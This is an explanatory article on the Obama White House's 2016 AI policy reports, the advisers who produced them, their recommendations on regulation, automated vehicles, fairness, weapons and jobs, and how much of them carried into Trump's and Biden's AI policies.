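# Barack Obama's technology advisers and the legacy of his AI policy

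## The advisers and how they produced the 2016 reports

In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, his science and technology advisers published the first US government reports devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The main one was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a broad policy report published on 12 October (the October report). A companion volume, the council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for government-funded research (the R&D plan). On 20 December, a month before Donald Trump took office, the Executive Office of the President added *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (the economy report).

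A small group in and around the White House science office produced the 2016 reports in under eight months. Its members expected fast progress in AI built for particular tasks, thought machines with general, human-level intelligence were decades away, and judged that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Some of their work continued after Obama left office, with Trump's officials revising the R&D plan in 2019 and Joe Biden's revising it again in 2023. But the group's offices had very little formal power, which limited what its reports could do.

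### Offices that advise and coordinate

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. The office advises the president on science and technology, including the science budget, and tries to coordinate the agencies' work. It does not regulate, and it cannot appropriate money, which is a power of Congress. Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview with former OSTP deputy director Tom Kalil, opens by describing the office's power as mainly advisory.

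The executive branch coordinates science policy across agencies through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which the director of OSTP manages. Its subcommittees consist of officials from departments that keep their own missions and budgets. The leaders of the group that produced the R&D plan acknowledged in their covering letter that the plan set no research agenda for any single agency, and that each would continue to follow its own priorities while coordinating with the others.

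The third institution was a new post, the US Chief Technology Officer (CTO). Obama had promised during his campaign to appoint a CTO, and he placed the post inside OSTP. In *Exit Memo*, their account of the office's eight years under Obama, Holdren and Smith (2017) described the CTO's mission as advising the president and senior staff on how to use data, technology and innovation to benefit the public.

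What can such people get done? Speaking on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (2023), Kalil counted five tools that the White House has:

- working with Congress on a law
- proposing a budget
- having agencies act under powers they already hold
- using the president's ability to bring people together
- recruiting new kinds of people into government

Congress has to agree before either of the first two has any effect. The AI advisers relied mostly on convening meetings and hoped that agencies would act on the results.

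Timing made this harder. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that an announcement is perhaps a third of the work, and that agencies near the end of an administration have more presidential instructions than they can carry out. Some agencies take a given instruction seriously, while others do the minimum. The October report appeared 100 days before the handover and was not an instruction. By Kalil's account, a policy survives a change of president if Congress has written it into law or if the civil servants who remain think it is a good idea, and only the second was possible for the AI reports.

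Kalil was also sceptical of reports in general. He described to Statecraft a familiar pattern in which someone at OSTP organises workshops, drafts a report, gets the agencies to clear it and puts it online, but the problem remains. He was not talking about AI, and he allowed that a research agenda may have some value, but his description fits the steps his colleagues took in 2016.

### Narrow AI and General AI

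The October report relies on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI, in the National Science and Technology Council's words, "addresses specific application areas" such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. The council described general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour would match or exceed a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

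In a footnote to the first definition, the council explained that Narrow AI is a set of separate problems, not a single technique. Researchers solve each problem with a shared toolkit plus some algorithms made for it. Because every application seemed to need its own methods, nobody had been able to extend one narrow solution into general intelligence. The council therefore saw a "broad chasm" between Narrow and General AI, and its low estimate of General AI's near-term importance rests partly on this view.

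### Who did what

John Holdren, a physicist who had advised Bill Clinton from outside government, directed OSTP and chaired the NSTC. He and Megan Smith, then US CTO, signed the letter at the front of the October report. Their signatures show that they approved the report but not who drafted which passage, and the acknowledgments thank the staff of OSTP and other agencies without naming anyone.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist from Princeton University, was one of Smith's deputies. He announced the AI initiative in May 2016, took part in the first workshop, and co-chaired the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee), which was formally responsible for the October report. His co-chair was Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.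 Garris also sat on the task force that wrote the R&D plan, the other October project.

Terah Lyons, a policy advisor to Smith, was the subcommittee's executive secretary. When OSTP asked the public for comments that summer, her name was on the notice, and people who commented by letter or fax wrote to her.

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, led the economic analysis. On 7 July he gave a speech in New York titled *Is This Time Different?*, which the R&D plan cited in setting out its assumptions about where AI was heading. The Executive Office of the President credited the economy report to a team that included staff from Furman's council, OSTP, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget.

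Kalil's part in the AI reports, if any, is hard to establish. He was deputy director of OSTP, first for policy and then for technology and innovation, but the lists of members at the front of the two October documents do not include him. He told Wiblin and Harris that he ran OSTP's transition team after the 2008 election, stayed on as Holdren's deputy, and built a team of about 20 people at any one time, each pursuing a few projects. The projects he usually names as his own are the National Nanotechnology Initiative (under Clinton), the BRAIN Initiative in neuroscience, and the law that let every agency offer prizes for innovation. *Tom Kalil*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, lists robotics and data science among his initiatives, but not AI.

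The absence of Kalil's name is weaker evidence that he was uninvolved than it would be for most people, because his team habitually gave credit to anyone who wanted it more. In June 2016, OSTP sought comment on eleven topics, including the use of incentive prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not exist yet) to speed up useful applications of AI. Kalil had championed both ideas for years. That doesn't establish that he wrote the question, since OSTP had other enthusiasts for prizes, some of whom he had hired. His accounts establish how the office worked, but they do not document any part he may have had in the AI reports.

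### From big data to the October report

Holdren and Smith presented the AI work as a continuation of earlier studies of big data and algorithms. In May 2014 the administration published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, and in the same year the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, issued a study of big data and privacy. The administration published another report, on algorithms and civil rights, in 2016. The October report raises concerns about justice, fairness and accountability when software makes decisions about people, which it describes as the same concerns the administration had raised in 2014.

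Felten announced that initiative on 3 May 2016. In a text preserved in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he promised four public workshops, a public report by the end of the year, and a new AI subcommittee that would first meet the following week. He described current AI as confined to narrow tasks and nothing like the adaptable intelligence of people, but warned that AI systems can behave in surprising ways. Much of the announcement was about government itself. The subcommittee was to work until the end of the administration to increase the use of AI in public services, perhaps through pilot projects in areas such as health, criminal justice and the environment.

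In its October report, the council counted five workshops, including a June session at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit in Palo Alto that was not part of the original series of four. The task force that produced the R&D plan worked separately and counted four.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
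| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The co-hosts also ran private meetings or conference sessions alongside each workshop, and government staff attended these.

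On 15 June, while the workshops were under way, the AI subcommittee directed the NSTC's standing group on computing research to write the R&D plan. That group formed a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm. The task force had instructions to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. It drew on the public comments and a survey of federal agencies' research spending.

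Those comments answered the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in the government's official journal on 27 June. The first four of its eleven topics matched those of the original workshops: law and governance, the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Others included the most important gaps in research, the training of scientists, universities' trouble keeping AI faculty, and data sets that could speed up the field. Respondents had 25 days to submit up to 2,000 words. OSTP received 161 responses, and Felten and Lyons (2016) released all of them on 6 September. The October report followed five weeks later, after the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents.

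### Whom the advisers consulted

The AI subcommittee had representatives from seven White House offices and 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency, NASA and the Social Security Administration. It had none from the independent regulatory commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

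Felten and Lyons described the respondents outside government as individuals, academics, researchers, non-profit organisations and companies. The workshops drew more on universities. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the speakers in Seattle included the AI researchers Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos, the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. The Computing Research Association's published programme for the Washington workshop listed the computer scientists David Parkes, Tom Dietterich and Milind Tambe, along with officials from a Maryland county and the Department of Energy. Google and Microsoft Research supported the New York workshop, which its organisers limited to the next five to ten years.

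The same names recur. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, co-hosted the Washington workshop and then answered the request for information. Greg Hager, the consortium's past chair, contributed to *The Future of AI* (Wright, 2016), the post announcing its response. Hager, Calo, Etzioni, Parkes and Tambe co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a Stanford study from September 2016 that the council cited in the October report for its history of the field. These were leading people in the field, and the government was right to consult them. But the consensus among experts that the council reported came from a fairly small community, whose members the advisers met several times in one summer.

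OSTP also heard from dissenters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with the opposite concern. In the center's submission, *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New (2016) urged officials not to succumb to "alarmist narratives" about AI as a threat to the economy or to human existence. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, MIRI called the October report very promising because OSTP had acknowledged the debate about long-term risk and recommended research on it.

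### Later careers

Lyons moved directly into AI policy. By April 2018 she was executive director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had founded to develop good practice in the field. In an interview that month with the accounting firm EY (2018), she recalled that Obama had taken a personal interest in the AI work. Kalil became chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. He now heads Renaissance Philanthropy, which, among other things, funds AI tools for mathematicians.

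Felten returned to Princeton and later served on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog over counterterrorism programmes. Smith founded shift7, a company that applies technology to social and environmental problems. Holdren and Furman both went to Harvard, where Furman has kept writing about AI and the economy.

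## What the 2016 reports recommended

Nineteen of the 23 recommendations in the October report concern what federal bodies should do. The other four are for companies, universities, AI professionals and institutions that work on social problems. None of the 23 proposes a new regulator for AI, and none outside transport would put a new legal duty on private companies.

### Starting from existing regulators

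The National Science and Technology Council began its advice on regulation with products that already have a regulator, such as cars and aircraft. When a manufacturer adds AI to one of these, the Council wanted officials to first assess which risks the AI reduces and which it increases. They would then check whether existing rules already cover those risks and, if not, decide how to adapt them. If the adapted rules would raise costs or delay useful products, officials would consider whether they could lighten the rules without making the public less safe or the market less fair.

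In practice, this order puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. Most respondents to OSTP's request for comments agreed with this approach. According to the council's summary, they generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. But they included companies and researchers whom such regulation would have restricted, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the approach.

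The approach depends on regulators who understand the technology. The council therefore recommended that agencies include technical experts in senior discussions of AI rules and borrow staff from universities and state governments through existing exchange schemes.

The approach also depends on there being a regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car makers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drone operators. A general-purpose program that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and writes software falls partly under many agencies, but no single agency is responsible for all of it. This mattered less in 2016, when nearly every AI product did one kind of task.

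### Automated vehicles

The council used self-driving cars and drones as its worked example. It expected automated cars to eventually become safer than human drivers, and perhaps to prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. The difficulty was showing that a particular car was safer than a human driver.

There is about one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If deaths occur at random at this rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*n*/100 million), which falls to 5 percent at about 300 million miles. A company would need roughly that many miles without a death before it could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers on this measure.

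Crashes tend to happen in rare situations, and a system that learns from examples handles a situation more reliably if its training data include something similar. The council gave the example of a skilled driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Airlines had ways to share data on incidents and near misses, but car makers had nothing comparable. The council therefore recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers on sharing more data (recommendation 7). It also recommended investment in an automated air traffic system that could handle both piloted and autonomous aircraft (recommendation 8), and asked the department to keep developing its rules for automated cars and drones (recommendation 9).

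The U.S. Department of Transportation had already begun this work in September 2016, when it released NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which had four parts. The first was guidance for manufacturers, built around a 15-point safety assessment that covered topics such as cybersecurity, data recording, how a car behaves after a crash, and the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The second was a model policy for the states, which the department hoped would produce a consistent national framework. The third explained how NHTSA could use its existing powers, for instance by granting exemptions for unusual designs or recalling unsafe cars, and the fourth discussed new powers it might seek.

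Brown's *Overview of the NHTSA's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) pointed out that the performance guidance was not yet legally binding. Existing safety standards still applied, but no specific legal barrier prevented the sale of a highly automated vehicle that met them and had a conventional design. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016) presented the policy as a starting point that officials expected to revise as comments and experience came in.

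A manufacturer could ignore the safety assessment without breaking any law. The case for using guidance anyway was that nobody yet knew which designs would work, so a detailed rule might have locked in the wrong one, and NHTSA could still recall a dangerous car. The same department had regulated drones more strictly, also through an existing agency. The FAA's rule for small drones, in force from August 2016, limited commercial flights to daylight, to 400 feet and to the operator's line of sight, and it banned flights over people. Operators had to wait for the FAA to relax these limits, which it planned to do as evidence of safety accumulated.

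Later events support the critics of voluntary guidance, at least for cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from companies testing on public roads. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which made mandatory some of the data sharing that the council had hoped to arrange voluntarily.

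### Decisions about individuals

Two recommendations cover AI systems that help decide what happens to individuals, such as whether a prisoner gets parole. Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies that use such systems should take extra care to ensure that they are effective and fair, based on evidence from testing. Recommendation 17 covers systems that state and local governments buy with federal grants. Agencies should review the terms of those grants to ensure that the systems are sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence.

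The second of these could influence courts and police forces, which are mostly state and local bodies. The federal government cannot simply tell them which software to use, but it can attach conditions to its funding. The council had the work of courts and police in mind. Speakers at the workshops had often cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which presented evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool that some judges used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending.

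The council stressed that software can be biased even if its developers are not. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to tell real names from false ones. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the model may learn that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably false. That rule can work well across the whole population but still misclassify the real names of people in a small ethnic group with its own set of first names.

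The effect can be large. In a hypothetical service with 9,900 users from a majority group and 100 from a minority, each group has its own 500 first names, all equally popular. About 20 people in the majority share each name, so almost nobody's name is unique. In the minority, the chance that a given person shares a name with none of the other 99 is (499/500)^99, or about 82 percent. The model would therefore treat around 82 of the 100 minority users as suspicious, although all of them gave their real names. This would happen because the minority is smaller, even though the data represent the population accurately and nobody intended any harm.

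Hardt also argued that models usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may make more mistakes about a small group even when the data are representative. This is why the council emphasized testing. One method it described is to give a system fictional cases and vary one attribute at a time, which can reveal unequal treatment even if the vendor keeps the design secret.

Neither recommendation reaches private employers, lenders or insurers that use such systems without federal money. The economy report, published two months later, went slightly further. It warned that hiring software trained on a company's current staff could exclude people unlike those employees. It suggested that further legal protections might be worth exploring but did not propose any.

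### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department already had a policy on autonomous weapons. A November 2012 directive required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons.

Recommendation 23 called on the government to finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for all agencies, consistent with international humanitarian law. The most relevant principles of that law require forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The council did not recommend a ban. It also did not adopt "meaningful human control", the standard that some governments favoured in talks at the United Nations, because nobody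 had defined the phrase. This left the officials still drafting the policy to decide how much human control a lethal weapon needs.

### Research that companies would not fund

The R&D plan's focus on areas that industry would neglect rests on an argument from economics. Basic research benefits everyone, but the firm that does it pays the whole cost, so firms do too little of it. The National Science and Technology Council expected industry to keep increasing its spending on AI, but wanted federal money for areas such as public health, social welfare, criminal justice, the environment and national security, along with long-term research in general. The plan set out seven strategies:

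1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Understand better what workforce AI research needs.

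The plan had no budget. It ended by recommending a framework to coordinate the agencies' spending and a study of the research workforce. However, the council did argue for more money in the October report. It estimated that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015 and expected about $1.2 billion for 2016. Because these figures exclude classified work, they understate what the military and intelligence agencies spent.

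The council cited economic studies suggesting that the country's total spending on research was a quarter to a half of the level best for growth. Those studies cover all kinds of research and do not show that AI in particular was underfunded. For that claim, the council relied on Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it, and on the agencies, which reported that AI researchers could productively use a large increase in funding.

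### Jobs at risk

Furman's economists had a harder task, because they had to forecast the effects of technology that mostly did not exist. The economy report combined the history of earlier technologies with two existing estimates of the share of jobs that machines could take over in the next decade or two, 47 percent and 9 percent.

The higher figure came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who directed a programme on technology and employment at Oxford (Oxford Martin School, 2016). In 2013 they had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, and used the answers to estimate the risk across the American workforce. The lower figure came from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that few jobs would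 disappear completely because most mix tasks that are easy to automate with others that are not.

The two studies had similar findings about who was most at risk. Furman's council sorted Frey and Osborne's results by wage and reported figures of 83 percent for jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more. The text describes these figures as shares of jobs under pressure, but the chart labels them as median probabilities of automation, which is a different measure. Under either interpretation, risk falls steeply as pay rises. The OECD's researchers found the same pattern by education, with 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school holding highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

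The economists made their own estimate for driving jobs. For each occupation that consists largely of driving, they judged how much of the work involves other tasks, then multiplied the number of jobs by the share that automated vehicles might replace or substantially change.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
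| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers, mainly ride-sharing | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

School bus drivers' jobs are rated less vulnerable to automation because someone still has to look after the children. In total, automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. This estimate does not subtract new jobs that cheaper transport might create, and the economists warned that the change could take years or decades.

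They also compared the larger estimates with normal job turnover. Shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. The important questions were how fast the losses came and whether they fell on people who could not easily move to other work. Workers who lose a job in a plant closure, for example, often still earn at least 10 percent less a decade later.

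### What the economists proposed

The economy report offered three strategies: invest in AI, educate people for the jobs it would create, and help those who lost out. The Executive Office of the President noted that the United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on helping people retrain and find work, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. Raising the main federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would match Germany's share. At $6,000 per person, the extra $15 billion would pay to retrain 2.5 million more people each year, compared with about 175,000 trained under the existing programme.

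Other proposals included two free years of community college, longer unemployment benefits, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital. Wage insurance would replace up to half of the earnings people lost when they had to take a lower-paid job. Furman opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He thought automation would not make most people unemployable, so the government should help them find new jobs rather than give up on keeping them employed.

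Most of this needed Congress, and much of it was already on Obama's agenda. The economists admitted that most of their strategies would be important with or without AI. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2*, a blog post from December 2016, criticised the weak wording and many caveats to be expected from a committee, but found some useful points. The caveats are easier to defend than the wording. If nobody can predict which workers AI will displace, it makes sense to strengthen programmes that help anyone who loses a job. But the administration had only a month left, too little time to get these measures passed, and the report did not rank its proposals for the next administration.

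### How the forecast has fared

The economists expected AI to raise demand for educated workers and lower it for others, as had happened in the computer age. They thought people kept an advantage in creativity, judgement and social intelligence, and listed software development among the kinds of work AI might expand.

Early evidence on young programmers points the other way. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. The number of software developers in that age group had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

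AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The Stanford team allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but that may not remove every such influence. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and reported in 2025 that chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours. There is good reason to doubt that skilled work is safe, but these studies do not show that AI has hurt skilled workers in general. They cover only the first few years of chatbots, so they cannot show how more capable systems affected employment in 2026.

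The ranking by wage was wrong because it relied on what experts in 2013 thought would be hard to automate. Language models proved good at writing text and code, which many well-paid people do daily, while cleaning a house still requires a capable robot. The economists partly anticipated this. They expected housecleaners to be safer from automation than drivers, and they saw that high salaries give companies a reason to automate skilled work, as tax software had already done with some accountants' work. They treated this as a possible complication, but they should have presented it as a second forecast.

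Driving has changed more slowly than the table might suggest. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive most of the country's trucks and buses. This does not refute the estimate, which allowed for the change to take decades, and Frey and Osborne's own period of one or two decades does not end until 2033.

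## What passed into Trump's and Biden's AI policy

Reused text, institutions that outlasted Obama's presidency, and people who stayed in government or returned to it are better evidence of the 2016 reports' influence than similarities between policies. Officials who face the same technology often reach the same ideas independently, so later policies can resemble the reports without being influenced by them. The evidence shows that the R&D plan clearly shaped the work of the next two administrations. There is much less evidence that the October report and the economy report did.

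### Reused text

Trump's officials began revising the R&D plan in autumn 2018. They asked the public whether any of its seven strategies needed changing and received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing a strategy. The National Science and Technology Council therefore kept all seven in its June 2019 edition and added an eighth, on government partnerships with companies, universities and allies.

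Most of the 2019 edition repeats the 2016 document. The council reprinted the original wording of the seven strategies, put its updates in shaded boxes at the top of each one, and warned that some of the older details might be out of date. It called the 2016 work "prescient" because other countries had since issued similar plans. The public's support for the strategies is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the respondents were researchers and research organisations, who had little reason to ask the government to fund fewer kinds of research.

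In May 2023, Biden's officials published the next edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. They reaffirmed the eight strategies, added a ninth on international collaboration, and stated that the document includes text from the 2016 and 2019 editions. But they rewrote far more than Trump's officials had, as the number of original subheadings kept word for word roughly indicates.

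| Strategy | Subheadings in 2016 | Unchanged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term research | 9 | 6 |
| Human-AI collaboration | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical, legal and social implications | 3 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 0 |
| Shared data and testing environments | 3 | 1 |
| Standards and benchmarks | 4 | 4 |

Eleven of the 28 subheadings from 2016 survived. (The workforce strategy had none that year.) This count doesn't measure how much the text under each heading changed. Technical goals such as better robots, better hardware and more benchmarks lasted well, but the parts about how AI should treat and work with people did not, at least in their original form.

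All of this concerns research policy. The council said in 2019 that its plan deliberately covered only research priorities and recommended no regulation. Neither the October report nor the economy report had a second edition.

### The AI subcommittee and a new law

The AI subcommittee, which Felten had expected to work until the end of Obama's term, has now lasted ten years. In 2019 it was responsible for maintaining the R&D plan, under a new Select Committee of research agency heads. The plan's 2023 edition lists four co-chairs and a mandate close to the original one, which is to follow AI progress in government, in industry and abroad, and to help coordinate federal work. In July 2025, Trump's second administration gave it the additional task of recommending minimum quality standards for the scientific data used to train AI models, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA,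 an archive of AI laws and policies.

The 2016 plan had also recommended a framework for coordinating the agencies' AI research. At the time, the National Science and Technology Council had several working groups that touched on AI but none devoted to it. In the 2019 edition, the council said it had set up a new structure to carry out this recommendation: the Select Committee for strategy, the AI subcommittee for operations, and a working group of research managers for technical expertise. This is probably the clearest case of Trump's officials acting on advice from Obama's, because they acknowledged doing so.

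Congress then turned the AI strategic plan, which Obama's advisers had first written in one summer, into a recurring legal duty. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, which Trump had vetoed over unrelated provisions and Congress passed over his veto. The act requires a strategic plan for AI within two years and updates at least every three years after that. Biden's officials were more than four months late with their plan.

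### Parker, Matheny and the civil servants

Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 plan, both went on to senior posts in the White House.

Parker joined OSTP under Trump and became its assistant director for AI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that she also served as deputy CTO and director of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates the work the 2020 act requires. She stayed on under Biden until 2022. In January 2025 she returned as OSTP's principal deputy director to help the office start quickly in Trump's second term, and she left that August.

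Matheny, the founder of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, joined Trump's Select Committee in 2018. In 2021 Biden gave him three posts at once, as a deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a deputy director of OSTP, and a coordinator at the National Security Council. He left in 2022 to run RAND, a research institute.

Less prominent officials provided continuity too. Four of the 27 people on the writing team for the 2023 edition had also worked on the 2016 plan: Faisal D'Souza of the office that coordinates federal computing research, Nikunj Oza of NASA, David Kuehn of the Transportation Department and Craig Schlenoff of NIST. Officials like these, who work on a plan under successive presidents, help explain why so much of its technical content lasted.

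Advisers' careers are weaker evidence of continuity than the text of policies, because people change their minds and work for presidents who want different things. In 2016 Parker helped write a plan that included a strategy on ethics, and in 2025 she was second in command at OSTP when the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

### Was Trump's strategy the first?

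In January 2021, as Trump's first term ended, the White House announced that his administration had issued "the first ever national AI strategy". In the same release, it said the R&D plan had been updated in 2019, but it did not mention the original plan.

Trump launched his AI strategy, the American AI Initiative, through Executive Order 13859 in 2019. It had five parts: more investment in AI research, access to federal data and computing power, technical standards, workforce training, and cooperation with allies. Most of these themes appear in the 2016 reports. O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of a book on American AI policy, argues that "today's American AI plan is essentially the 2016 plan", since seven of its eight strategies are the same. It also accuses OSTP of keeping Obama's work from Trump so that he could claim a series of firsts.

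The argument about the text is correct for the R&D plan, which was only one part of Trump's policy. The accusation of concealment is harder to believe. Michael Kratsios, then Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, signed a public letter at the front of the 2019 edition that credits the 2016 plan. Next TV's *White House Updates AI R&D Plan* also described the document as an update of one from Obama's presidency. OSTP was open about the plan's origins in 2019, but the White House left them out when it was claiming credit two years later.

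Trump's order arguably went beyond the recommendations of Obama's advisers because it gave agencies instructions. It required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority when they drew up their budgets. It also called for guidance on how agencies should regulate AI and for a federal plan on technical standards. Disruptive Competition Project's *The American AI Initiative*, an industry commentary from March 2019, even said that the United States had lacked a comprehensive national AI plan before the order.

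Trump's 2019 executive order on AI could not appropriate money. American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) called it an important first step that left the level of research spending and education funding unsettled. A PCMag story republished by Entrepreneur also criticized the lack of detail on funding and timelines. The order called for agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but Stanford researchers found in December 2022 that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not done so.

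Trump's budget office issued the guidance in November 2020, and its contents would have been familiar to Obama's advisers. The office told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, avoid holding back innovation needlessly, and consider pilot programmes and voluntary standards as alternatives to regulation. Trump issued the first executive order devoted to AI policy, but his national strategy was not the first.

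### Fairness under Biden

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It set out five protections for people affected by automated systems:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from discrimination by algorithms
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- access to a human who can consider a problem and fix it

The Blueprint addressed the same concern as the October report's two recommendations on decisions about individuals, but it covered far more, including private employers, landlords and lenders. Like the 2016 advice, it was not legally binding.

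The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. By 2022 Biden's officials had six more years of research on biased software to draw on. In 2018, for instance, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Findings like this would have put fairness on the agenda of most Democratic administrations.

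The narrower idea that the government should test the AI it uses has done better than the Blueprint. In December 2020 Trump signed an order that set principles for federal use of AI and, according to the White House's summary, told agencies to list where they used it. In March 2024 Biden's budget office required agencies to test AI systems that affect people's rights or safety and assess their impact. Trump's budget office replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept requirements for testing and impact assessments where AI has a major effect on people. Agencies now have to do roughly what Obama's advisers recommended, although each administration had its own reasons.

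### Biden's executive order and Obama's part in it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it follows the approach of the October 2016 report. The order gave most of the work to existing agencies and did not create a new regulator. The agencies were to deal with AI in health care, housing, employment and other areas under laws they already enforced.

The order differed from the 2016 approach in how it treated general-purpose models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

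In 2016 the council had only asked industry to keep the government informed about AI progress (recommendation 12). Biden required the largest developers to do so. His requirement applied to the model itself, even before anyone had built it into a product such as a car or medical device. This partly filled a gap in the 2016 approach, which worked best for products that already had a regulator.

Obama was directly involved in the order. NBC News reported in November 2023, citing aides to both men, that he had advised the White House on AI for about five months at Biden's request. He held video meetings with senior staff and spoke with technology companies. The report is good evidence that he was involved, but weak evidence of how much he influenced the order, because the aides had some interest in presenting the two presidents as partners and the report does not establish that he was responsible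 for any particular provision.

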